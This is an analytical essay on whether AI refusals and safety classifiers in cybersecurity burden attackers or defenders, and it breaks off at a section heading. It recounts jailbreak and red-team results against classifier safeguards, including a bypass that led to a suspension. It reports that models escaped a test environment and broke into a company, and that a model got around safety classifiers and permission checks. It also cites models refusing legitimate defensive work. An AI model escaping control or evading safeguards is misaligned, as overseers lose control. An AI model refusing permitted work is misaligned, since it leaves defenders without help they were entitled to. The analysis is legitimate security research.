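Attackers also don't have to use one model for everything. Cisco Talos advises defenders to use a less restricted model for whatever a commercial model refuses, and attackers can do the same. They need the second model only for the steps the first one refuses, so the success of the attack depends on how well the second model can do those steps.

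### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, an AI agent broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI later traced the intrusion to its own models, which had escaped from a test environment. Hugging Face had to switch models during the emergency, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes what happened when the company tried to investigate.

The intruder had left a log of more than 17,000 events. The responders wanted AI agents to reconstruct the order of events, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first tried leading models through commercial APIs, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests, which contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code.

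Hugging Face didn't name the models until its technical report of 27 July. According to the report, Anthropic's Opus and Fable models "refused a large part of that work" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, noze's summary of the report, adds that the guardrails treated taking an exploit apart the same way as launching one.

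The team moved to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI (Z.ai), and ran a compressed version of it on its own machines. This also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

Hugging Face doesn't say how long the refusals delayed its work, but it was probably hours at most, since it says its agents did in hours what would usually take days. Even a short delay can matter, because responders need to know which credentials an intruder took before they can be sure of cancelling them all. Hugging Face was unusually well placed to run a substitute model, since open-weight models are its business. A company with no substitute, or no staff who knew how to run one, might have had to do the work by hand.

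That business also gives the company an interest in its conclusion that defenders should have their own capable model ready before an attack. Four days after the disclosure, it hosted a guide to doing so, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). But the disclosure adds that the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. Clement Delangue, one of the company's founders, went further on X, writing that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions", especially open ones (reproduced in AsiaOne, *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, 2026).

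Many people have cited the incident as proof that refusals favour attackers. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting research fellow at King's College London, told reporters that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models creates an "asymmetric disadvantage". The incident supports his claim about defenders, but it is poor evidence about attackers because the intruder was a set of test models that had escaped, not a criminal who had looked for a way round refusals.

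### Testimony from other defenders

Models have also refused to help defenders in less dramatic circumstances. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter in a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, describes a team that wanted a security review of its own open-source project, OpenWorker. The team tried Fable 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Both refused, one by stopping work early and the other by proposing to hand the job to a less capable model.

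OODA Loop's *How AI guardrails are impeding the work of offensive cybersecurity researchers* extends the complaint to people who look for flaws and write exploits for a living, and blames the vetting programmes as well as the guardrails. It is less clear how many of these refusals are mistakes, because while some offensive researchers report what they find to the software's maker, others sell exploits to governments, and an AI developer might reasonably not want to help with that.

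According to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026), refusals are pushing security companies that build products on these models to combine several models and to run open-weight ones themselves. Such redesigns are somewhat better evidence than complaints, because they cost money. But companies have other reasons to use several models, including price and privacy, and a vendor that has already redesigned its product has a reason to play up the problem it solves.

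All of this is testimony, which can't show how often models refuse, because people who get the help they wanted seldom write about it. In the student competition that Campbell and colleagues studied, models refused about one request in eight, but those models were older and the work was much simpler.

### What refusals cost attackers

An attacker whose request is refused at least loses time. Someone with little skill may be hindered more, because they may not know how else to ask or whether a partial answer is useful. There is little direct evidence on how many people give up after a refusal.

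Some refusals clearly don't hinder attackers more than defenders. AsiaOne reports that in recent breaches involving AI, attackers got around refusals by convincing models that the work was legitimate and defensive. But the attackers had to put effort into this deception, and they evidently still preferred a model that refuses some requests, at least for part of the job. Known breaches are also a biased sample, because if a refusal makes someone abandon an attack, there is no breach to investigate.

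Refusals also leave evidence. A developer that runs its own model can see the refused requests, connect them to an account, check the account's other activity, and close the account. AISI points out that this monitoring requires control over access to the model, which a developer gives up when it publishes the model's files. Training a model to refuse doesn't require such control, but AISI says that people who have the files can often undo the training easily. GLM-5.2 seemed to resist jailbreaks better than other Chinese open-weight models, but the US standards agency NIST (2026) notes that anyone who runs such a model on their own machines can get round its safeguards.

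A refusal that drives an attacker to an open-weight model may leave them with a weaker tool, but the developer can no longer monitor what they do. Whether the refusal helps on balance depends on how much weaker the tool is and how often monitoring would have caught the attacker in time.

Moving to an open-weight model is not very difficult. Running a large one at home takes expensive hardware, but other companies rent out access. One open-weight model, GLM-5.2, rose quickly up the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Some of these companies may monitor their customers, so an attacker who rents access might still be noticed.

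Open-weight models are also cheap, and attackers may prefer them for that reason alone. AISI estimated that one long run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that security researchers worry models like GLM-5.2 make advanced hacking much cheaper and more accessible.

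Attackers appear to be using open-weight models. *AI Without Guardrails Is Driving a New Era of Cybercrime* (Alger, 2026) cites a finding by ThreatDown, a security vendor, that the AI tools behind current incidents are increasingly open and mainstream. This could mean that refusals are driving criminals away from the leading models, or that criminals, like everyone else, are using more open-weight models because these have become good and cheap.

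### How far behind open-weight models are

If the best open-weight model were as good as the best commercial one, refusals would do little more to attackers than make them switch models. AISI tried to measure the gap between the two in mid-2026, using two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a particular flaw, at four levels of difficulty. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well at every level as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier.

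The second was a set of simulated networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack by itself. One of them, called The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that AISI thinks would take a human expert around 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 on average and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. AISI considers this weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so getting through one is easier than attacking a well-protected company.

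AISI therefore estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. It warned that the estimate might not hold for the sudden improvement in April from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

Later test results are mixed on whether open-weight models have matched that improvement. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 shortly before its files became public in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the latest leading models.

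Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Zhipu AI's GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits by itself, the ability that had led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview five months earlier. They used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu AI and benefits if customers and governments worry about models with weaker safeguards.

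Irregular, which sells tests of this kind to AI developers, found a larger gap in longer attacks. In October, GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but GLM-5.3 still trailed the leading models. Kovacs (2026), in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have since beaten the most difficult simulated network AISI has built.

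Open-weight models thus seem to catch up on individual exploits sooner than on long attacks. Attackers still can't get some of the leading models' capabilities elsewhere, so refusing to provide them has some value, though perhaps only for about half a year in each case. Defenders can use that time to find and fix the flaws that the next open-weight model will be able to exploit. Half a year is not long for this, given how slowly maintainers were patching the bugs that Anthropic had reported. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) quotes a warning from the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, that assumptions about cyber risk "can become outdated in months, not years".

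### When both sides switch models

An invented example shows how the gap combines with the number of people who give up. Suppose 100 people want to attack something, and 30 would succeed with a leading model that refused nothing. If the model refuses instead, 20 people get past the refusals and still succeed 30% of the time, 50 switch to an open-weight model, and 30 give up.

| Success rate with the open-weight model | People who give up | Successful attacks |
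|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 11 |
| 30% (as good as the leading model) | 30 | 21 |
| 30% (as good as the leading model) | 0 (they switch too) | 30 |

Refusals prevent 19 attacks in the first row and none in the last. Even when the open-weight model has caught up completely, they prevent nine attacks if 30 people give up. Refusals are therefore useless against attackers only if open-weight models are good enough and hardly anyone is put off by having to find one. The tests address the first condition, but there is very little evidence on the second.

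Defenders who switch models lose the same months of progress, but how much this hinders them depends on the task. GLM-5.2 analysed Hugging Face's logs in hours, yet it stalled a third of the way through AISI's long attack. Hugging Face seems to have lost little by using the weaker model, apart from the time needed to set it up. A team looking for undiscovered flaws in its own software would probably lose more, since it needs much the same abilities as an attacker.

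This suggests that refusals are hardest to justify for work that open-weight models already do well, because they delay defenders in the middle of an incident and barely hinder attackers who can get the same help elsewhere. Refusals make more sense for work that only the leading models can do, provided that defenders can still get that help. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its programme for vetted users only after the break-in. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, drew a similar conclusion from the incident, telling reporters that developers should rethink who gets access instead of abandoning safeguards.

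The line between these two kinds of work also changes over time. If open-weight models are about half a year behind, a refusal that keeps an ability from attackers in January may mostly hinder defenders by July. A developer that never revisits its refusals will gradually shift their burden from attackers to defenders.

### Data that could settle the balance

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports about misuse they have caught. Counts of banned accounts don't reveal much about refusals, because a ban may result from monitoring that would have worked just as well if the model had refused nothing. A more useful report would track what happened after the first refusal on every account used for clearly malicious requests. Some users would stop, some would reword the request and get an answer, and some would carry on with other parts of the attack. The report would also need to give the time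 between the first refusal and the first useful answer, since a week's delay hinders an attacker much more than a minute's.

Such a report couldn't show where people went after they left. Investigators who recover an attacker's tools can sometimes find out which model they used, and counting these cases across many break-ins would show how often attackers rely on open-weight models. But identifying the model is hard. In the first days of the Hugging Face investigation, the company had a log of everything the intruder did but couldn't tell whether the model involved was a jailbroken commercial one or an unrestricted open-weight one.

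Incident records can also show whether AI is helping attackers. In February 2026 the security company NCC Group, which responds to many break-ins, saw little sign of AI carrying out attacks, as opposed to helping with deception. NCC Group's *International AI Safety Report* (2026) said that AI carrying out attacks would probably show up as faster and more competent attackers. The February observation came before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, so the same records from later in the year would be a useful comparison. A rise in AI-run attacks would still not show what refusals had prevented, because nobody knows how large the rise would have been without them.

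An experiment could better isolate the effect of refusals. Researchers could recruit people with different levels of skill and ask them to attack a simulated network. One group would use a leading model with its refusals, another the same model without them, and a third the best open-weight model. Comparing the first two groups would show how much refusals hinder attackers who have no alternative, and the third group's results would show how much of that hindrance disappears when attackers switch to an open-weight model. Repeating the experiment with defenders, using log analysis and repairs as the tasks, would let researchers compare how much refusals hinder each side, in hours lost and tasks left unfinished.

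The results would need to be weighted by damage. Linder and colleagues think a few attacks do the most harm. If skilled groups carry out most of those attacks, refusals could stop nine in ten would-be attackers and still prevent only a small part of the damage. Delays to defenders need to be weighted too, because an hour lost on a routine review does far less harm than an hour lost while an intruder is still inside the network.

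## Can separate classifiers provide the boundary?

When Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on general release on 9 June 2026, it relied heavily on separate safety classifiers, rather than the model's own refusals, to keep attackers out. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem. It has published a good deal about how the classifiers work and how they held up, so Fable 5 is a useful test of whether classifiers can prevent misuse that trained refusals don't.

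### From probe to fallback

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, describes how the cybersecurity safeguards work:

1. A probe screens all traffic by checking the model's internal activations.
2. If the probe flags something as suspicious, the conversation goes to a second classifier, which is a language model trained for this purpose.
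3. The second classifier's judgment, combined with the probe's, determines whether to block the conversation.
4. On most interfaces, a blocked request then goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answers in Fable's place. This handover is called a fallback.

Anthropic trained the cyber classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added versions that imitated the jailbreaks it was most worried about, and then attacks that its automated testers had generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model works as an agent, because it thinks those make widespread abuse possible.

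Using two stages saves money and reduces false alarms. As an invented example, suppose the probe flags 99.5% of harmful conversations and 10% of harmless ones, and the second classifier blocks 99.5% of the harmful conversations it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together they block 99% of harmful conversations (0.995 × 0.995) and only 0.5% of harmless ones (0.10 × 0.05), and the more expensive classifier processes only about a tenth of the traffic. However, a harmful conversation gets through if either stage misses it, so an attacker who evades the probe doesn't have to evade the second classifier.

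The fallback limits what an attacker gains only to the extent that Opus 4.8 is worse than Fable at the task. Opus 4.8 is much worse at building exploits. In a test on flaws in the Firefox browser, the model behind Fable, with its safeguards off, produced a working exploit in 221 of 250 attempts, compared with about 22 for Opus 4.8. The gap is much smaller for reproducing known vulnerabilities from a description, where the model behind Fable succeeded 83.8% of the time and Opus 4.8 succeeded 78.1% of the time. The fallback therefore greatly reduces help with building exploits while keeping most of the bug-finding ability, which suits defenders who mainly want to find bugs.

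The block may also come late. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can exploit flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, but only after 27 turns on average. Much of the work before the flag may have been reading code and setting up, which would be of little use to an attacker.

### Four categories of use

Cloudflare's staff couldn't find out what policy was behind the refusals they encountered. Fable 5's classifiers at least have a written policy, which Anthropic published after the model returned from its suspension in July. The policy divides cybersecurity work into four categories.

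| Category | Examples | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, writing malware, hiding from antivirus software | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (hired break-in attempts), building exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it knows are legitimate |
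| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow in many cases, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, log analysis, responding to incidents, taking malware apart to study it | Allow |

The list gives honest users a much better idea of where they stand than a model's unexplained refusals do. But the line between the two middle categories is hard to apply because it depends on whether "other widely available models" can find the same flaw. Nobody knows that until the model has found it, and the answer changes whenever a competitor releases a better model. A classifier has to decide during the conversation, so it can only guess from things like the kind of code involved.

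The policy also describes what Anthropic intends, which is not always what happens. It lists log analysis, incident response and the study of malware as benign, so refusing them is a mistake by Anthropic's own standard. Yet Hugging Face said that after its systems were broken into in July, Anthropic's models, including Fable, largely refused these kinds of work.

The safety margin, by contrast, is deliberate. A short calculation shows why a developer might choose to block requests that are probably harmless. Let p be the probability that a request is harmful, M the cost of answering a harmful request, and F the cost of blocking a harmless one. Letting the request through costs p × M on average, and blocking it costs (1 − p) × F. Blocking is the cheaper choice when

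p > F / (F + M)

If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, the developer should block anything with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. A fallback makes false alarms less harmful, since the user still gets an answer from a decent model. If it cuts the harm of a false alarm to a tenth, the threshold drops to about 0.01%, and the developer can justify an even wider margin.

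Anthropic made Fable 5's margin much larger than in any earlier launch, accepting that this would frustrate users, because it wanted to make the model's other abilities widely available. It made the same trade-off for biology, where Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says misuse could be catastrophic. Blocked biology requests go to a newer model, Opus 5. The calculation's weak point is that nobody has good figures for M or F. A developer also bears only part of F, because most of it falls on the defender who loses an afternoon to a false alarm.

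### Why most blocks are false alarms

Even a very accurate classifier will mostly block harmless requests if harmful ones are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one request in 10,000 is harmful, and that a classifier catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 harmful ones and 49,995 harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless |
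|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 999,900 |
| Blocked | 99 | 49,995 |
| Let through | 1 | 949,905 |

The classifier correctly blocks 99 requests and wrongly blocks about 50,000, so about one block in 500 stops something harmful. Catching every harmful request would add one correct block, so better detection would hardly change this ratio. For half of the blocks to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.01%.

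If the 99 harmful requests would have led to serious attacks, blocking them might still justify 50,000 answers from a slightly weaker model. But a block isn't good evidence that a customer is an attacker, so a developer shouldn't close an account because of a single block.

At launch, Anthropic said that Fable's safeguards would trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The 5% in the example is a false-alarm rate per request, and a session can contain many requests. If each request had a 0.1% chance of triggering the safeguards, 4.9% of 50-request sessions would trigger them (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). If each request had a 5% chance, about 92% of such sessions would. Anthropic's figure is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate per request far below the one in the example.

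Anthropic's 5% figure is also an average over all users, most of whom aren't doing security work. Suppose that 3% of sessions involve security, and that the safeguards trigger in all of those and in 1% of the others. The overall rate would be about 4%, which is under 5%, even though security researchers would hit a block in every session.

Security researchers complained that simple tasks like analysing code set off the filters, which they blamed on keywords, according to *Les chercheurs en cybersécurité sont mécontents des mesures de sécurité*, an article on the French site Developpez.com. 10a Labs, one of the firms Anthropic hired to test the safeguards, found that the classifiers responded to the broader pattern of an operation and not just to risky words. Both accounts could be right, since Anthropic had set the classifiers to block a good deal of ordinary bug-hunting however it was worded.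 In June, Anthropic cited the complaints as a sign of how strong its safeguards were.

Published error rates can make the burden look smaller than it is. Anthropic counts a block as a false positive only if the classifier was not supposed to block that kind of use. When the classifier blocks an honest penetration tester, it is applying the policy as intended, so the block doesn't count, although the tester loses just as much time. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of harmless requests on sensitive subjects through the API. But the test covered sixteen policy areas, most of them unrelated to hacking, and an answer from the fallback model presumably didn't count as a refusal.

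### How the safeguards held up against testers

Before the launch, Anthropic had several groups try to break the safeguards. Most used a set of realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or building ransomware. Anthropic chose tasks that its older models could usually do, so a failure would normally mean the safeguards had worked, not that the task was too hard.

| Tester | Effort | Result |
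|---|---|---|
| Britain's AISI | A few hours | A jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws |
| AISI, continued | About two more days | Sometimes several steps of a malicious job, but no reliable way to complete a long one |
| Public bug bounty | About 100,000 attempts, roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
| Private bug bounty | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
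| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed |
| Trajectory Labs | Five days to adapt its main approach | One Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | About 20 hours on one ransomware task | No success |
| ALICE | Not stated | No task completed, but inconsistent blocking of borderline requests |

Nobody found a universal jailbreak. The same automated attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and 57% with Opus 4.8, each with its usual safeguards, so the new classifiers made a large difference. An attacker whose request falls back to Opus 4.8 therefore gets a model that is less capable but easier to jailbreak.

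The bug bounties are weaker evidence than their size suggests. Participants had no API access, so they couldn't automate their attacks properly or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers could do both. The public bounty also tested a version of Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards, not Fable. By the rule of three, no successes in 2,000 submissions puts the success rate below about 0.15%, but only for attempts made under those restrictions. Anthropic's automated attacker, which could go back after a block, did better.

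AISI's result is the most worrying, because it got harmful answers to single requests within hours by developing its own jailbreaks. Another outside tester, which Anthropic doesn't name, tried 30 published jailbreaks and got no such answers. The difference suggests that the safeguards are much better at stopping people who copy known jailbreaks than experts who can invent new ones. AISI warned that its results were interim and based on a short period of testing, and that the time it needed was not a measure of how Fable compared with other models. It was still working on a version of the attack for longer tasks when Anthropic released the model.

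Anthropic expected the classifiers to survive several days of continuous attack by top experts, and planned to update them quickly if somebody published a universal jailbreak. Delaying attackers helps only if somebody detects the attack and responds in time. For Fable, that depends on Anthropic's monitoring, and the company began keeping customers' data for 30 days partly to investigate jailbreaks.

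### Amazon's bypass and the June suspension

This approach had its first public test almost immediately. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, found the bypass that led to the government's export control order of 12 June. They used it to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. According to Anthropic, the order letter gave no details of the security concern, and the government had described its evidence only verbally.

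Anthropic later tested several other public models to support its reply that they could find the same flaws. It reported that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify them. All eight models it tried could write the same demonstration exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. This is fairly strong evidence that the incident itself gave attackers nothing new, although Anthropic had an interest in the result and didn't publish its prompts or the number of tries. A model can also find a flaw more easily when it has been pointed to the right code.

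The tests could not rule out that taking the same method further would unlock something worse, which was closer to what worried the government. Anthropic answered that the bypass had only reached into the safety margin.

Anthropic reported that the classifier it trained in response to Amazon's report blocked the technique described there in over 99% of cases. In a very small fraction of cases, the model might still give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. A variation on the technique, which the figure doesn't cover, might succeed more often. Researchers at CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, examined the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

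Fable 5 came back on 1 July, less than three weeks after the suspension. The new classifier raised more false alarms, which disrupted the work of ordinary programmers. According to Anthropic's own evidence, the gap in the safeguards that it closed had let through nothing dangerous.

### Scoring the severity of a jailbreak

The dispute would have been easier to settle if the two sides had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak. The draft scale that Anthropic is working on with its partners, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity or CJS, runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is supposed to be several times more serious than the one below. Anthropic describes how to work out the level:

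1. Score the capability gain, meaning how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output at the level of an expert, or that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused. If the score is zero, stop there: the jailbreak is CJS-0.
2. Score its breadth. A technique that works on only one vulnerability gets zero.
3. Score how easily someone who knows the technique could turn it into a working attack.
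4. Score how easily an attacker could discover the technique. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, can get zero.
5. Add up the four scores to get a provisional level. Reviewers can raise it if they think the total understates the danger, but they can't lower it.

Because the scale compares a jailbreak with existing tools, the same jailbreak can become less severe over time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find the flaw then, when no other tool could, would have been serious. One that lets a model find it today is rated CJS-0, because any scanner can detect it.

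The same rule would put Amazon's bypass at CJS-0 if Anthropic's tests of weaker models were right. An agreed scale of this kind would have helped Anthropic's case in June, which matters when judging a draft that Anthropic wrote soon afterwards. The scale is based on what testers have seen a jailbreak do, so it can miss what other people might do with it. Testers can reduce that problem by trying the jailbreak on many more tasks before they score its breadth.

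Adding the scores also treats very different dangers as equal. A jailbreak that scores 4 for capability gain and zero on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four, but the first could give an expert a severe new weapon, while the second is mildly bad in every way. Reviewers can raise the level in such cases. Anthropic's example is a jailbreak that works unreliably on a single target but reveals a critical, hard-to-find flaw in widely used software. This discretion makes the scale more sensible but less objective, since two reviewers could easily disagree about when to raise a level.

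### Changes in Fable 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic has since narrowed what the classifiers block. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, announced that the model would look for vulnerabilities in source code for anyone, as Opus 5 already did. The classifiers still block searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies usually ship software. Anthropic regards work on compiled programs as more often offensive because attackers often have only the compiled program, while defenders normally have their own source code.

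This line is easier for a classifier to apply than one that depends on what other models can find, because the conversation shows whether the code is source or compiled. But it lets some attackers through, since many target open-source software, whose source code is public. It also blocks some defenders, since a company may need to check a compiled program that it bought. Under the new rule, Cloudflare's request to search its own code should go through, but its request for a working exploit would still be blocked unless it had special access.

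Anthropic also reported that Fable 5.1 blocked far less defensive coding than Fable 5, but still more than Opus 5 because the company kept a wider safety margin for the more capable model. Anthropic measured this on samples of real traffic, which is better than invented prompts, but it used another language model to identify the purely defensive sessions. If that model makes some of the same mistakes as the classifier, the comparison will miss them.

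The new safeguards on Fable 5.1 seemed about as hard to break as those on Fable 5, since Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against both. Trajectory Labs spent roughly 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. Its testers got an exploit in four sessions, but each time a weaker model supplied the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have produced similar results without Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 mostly gave kinds of help that its policy allows, so a classifier strict enough to block that help would also have blocked a lot of ordinary work.

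Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. In early tests, it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, and about 60% fewer in cybersecurity (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). It still blocks penetration testing and exploit writing, and sends those requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic says its safeguards are as robust as before.

That last claim matters more than the 60%. Any developer can reduce the number of blocks by raising the classifier's threshold, but the classifier will then miss more harmful requests. Avoiding that requires a classifier that is better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Anthropic's claim implies that it has built one, but a higher threshold could produce the same fall in blocks, so evidence for the claim has to come from attempts to break the safeguards.

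### Classifiers compared with trained refusals

Safety classifiers are also trained models, and they share some weaknesses with trained refusals. In Saebo and colleagues' tests, a few introductory sentences changed how often requests got through, even though providers' filters made nearly all the refusals. In JFrog's malware test, planted text about weapons apparently set off the same kind of filter. Classifiers also work only on the developer's own service, so they can't prevent misuse of open-weight models that attackers run themselves.

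Separate classifiers are much easier to adjust than a model's own refusals, though. A developer can move a classifier's threshold, replace the classifier or restrict it to one subject without changing the underlying model. Anthropic adjusted its classifiers after Amazon's report, and again when it decided to allow searches of source code. Changing what a model itself refuses usually means training it further, which can change other behaviour too. When Anthropic tested its models without the extra safeguards, Mythos 5 gave a harmless response to 97.1% of harmful requests, and Mythos 5.1 to 94.7%. We can learn little about hacking from this test, which covers subjects from drugs to violence, but it shows that a new model can be somewhat worse at refusing than its predecessor even when nobody intends it.

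The effect of classifiers is also easier to measure than that of trained refusals, because a developer can run the same model with and without classifiers. A model trained without refusals would be a different model, so the comparison would be less clean. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026), a post by a pseudonymous blogger, points to a benchmark table that Anthropic published with Fable 5.1. Fable scored 5.1 points lower than the otherwise identical Mythos on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, and Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cyber safeguards that had triggered on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

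Measuring how many attacks the classifiers miss is harder. Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score in Anthropic's test of harmful requests, so the test can no longer show whether a new version is better or worse. Nearly all the published results also come from Anthropic or from testers it worked with, and outsiders can't see the thresholds. A government agency or independent laboratory with the same access could check them. Checking refusals that are spread throughout a model's training would be much harder.

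Classifiers have to withstand human attackers, and they may increasingly have to withstand the capable models they monitor, which can treat them as obstacles. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks to finish a user's task. These and similar cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored responses, and Anthropic saw no sign that the model had aims of its own.

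Classifiers come closer to a safety boundary than trained refusals do. Anthropic can state roughly what they block, and experts need hours or days to get past them instead of a retry. But AISI did get past them, at least for single questions. How much protection is enough depends on what the underlying model can do.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The passage is from *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which argues for slowing AI development enough to manage its risks, and is reproduced in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026).

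Amodei announced the pause three weeks after Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 with safeguards it described as strong. These positions are consistent if more capable models need stronger safeguards. Classifiers that resist experts for a few days may be adequate when a jailbreak yields an exploit that other models could also write, but not if a single jailbreak lets someone carry out a complete attack on a well-defended network, because the damage could be done before anyone could update the classifiers.

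## Judging a request by its content, its stated purpose or the person's identity

Classifiers and trained refusals both need a rule for telling acceptable requests from unacceptable ones. The rule can depend on a request's technical content, its stated purpose, or the user's identity. Anthropic's four categories for Fable 5 depend mostly on content. One way to compare content, purpose and identity is by whether each would make decisions more consistent, so that a person who asks for the same work twice gets the same answer regardless of the wording and surrounding files.

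### Rating the technical content

In February 2026, Irregular published its framework for judging content, which Britain's AISI partly funded. In it, Linder and colleagues rate each request on five dimensions, each with four or five levels. The table applies these dimensions to two requests about the same published flaw. The ratings are only illustrative, and an exploit for software that runs hospitals or power stations would deserve a much higher risk rating.

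| Dimension | What it measures | Explaining the flaw | Building a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the answer would complete | Minimal | Meaningful |
| Offensive risk | The harm that could follow if the user is an attacker | Low | Medium |
| Technical complexity | The expertise the answer would show | Apprentice (1–3 years' experience) | Practitioner (3–10 years) |
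| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve the user's security | Moderate | Moderate |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often honest users ask for this | Quite common | Quite uncommon |

Contribution and complexity together indicate how much an answer would raise an attacker's chance of success. An answer raises it a lot if it completes most of an attack and would otherwise take an expert to produce, but hardly at all if a novice could find it with a web search. Offensive risk measures how much harm a successful attack would do. Benefit and frequency estimate how much defenders as a group would lose from a refusal.

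Since developers have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept, Linder and colleagues give three example policies and list how each would treat various combinations of ratings. Only the most permissive policy would allow a request rated like the exploit. Two policies would allow a request rated like the explanation but less common among honest users, while the strictest would block it. This is odd, because the researchers describe the strictest policy as allowing anything with low risk and at least moderate benefit. They also say this policy would certainly block too much legitimate work.

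The ratings can separate requests that older classifications treat as identical. For example, one request asks how to make a program start automatically on a Windows computer, and another asks how to do the same on a Cisco network device. Three standard attack classifications put both in the same category. Irregular's experts rated the Cisco request as riskier, more complex and less common, because administrators routinely set up Windows programs this way and detection is weaker on network devices.

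Linder and colleagues didn't test whether this would make a model's decisions more consistent. They told their experts to ignore the stated purpose, so it could hardly affect the experts' ratings, but it might still sway a model. A simple test would be to have a model rate the same request with several different introductions and count how often the ratings change.

Even the experts sometimes disagreed, for example on whether extracting data from a Windows file that stores account passwords takes an apprentice or a practitioner. Linder and colleagues call the frequency ratings "highly subjective". Small disagreements also add up over five dimensions. If an automatic rater repeats each rating 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, it will repeat all five only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Many changes wouldn't affect the decision, but those close to a policy's cut-off would.

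### Splitting a task into parts

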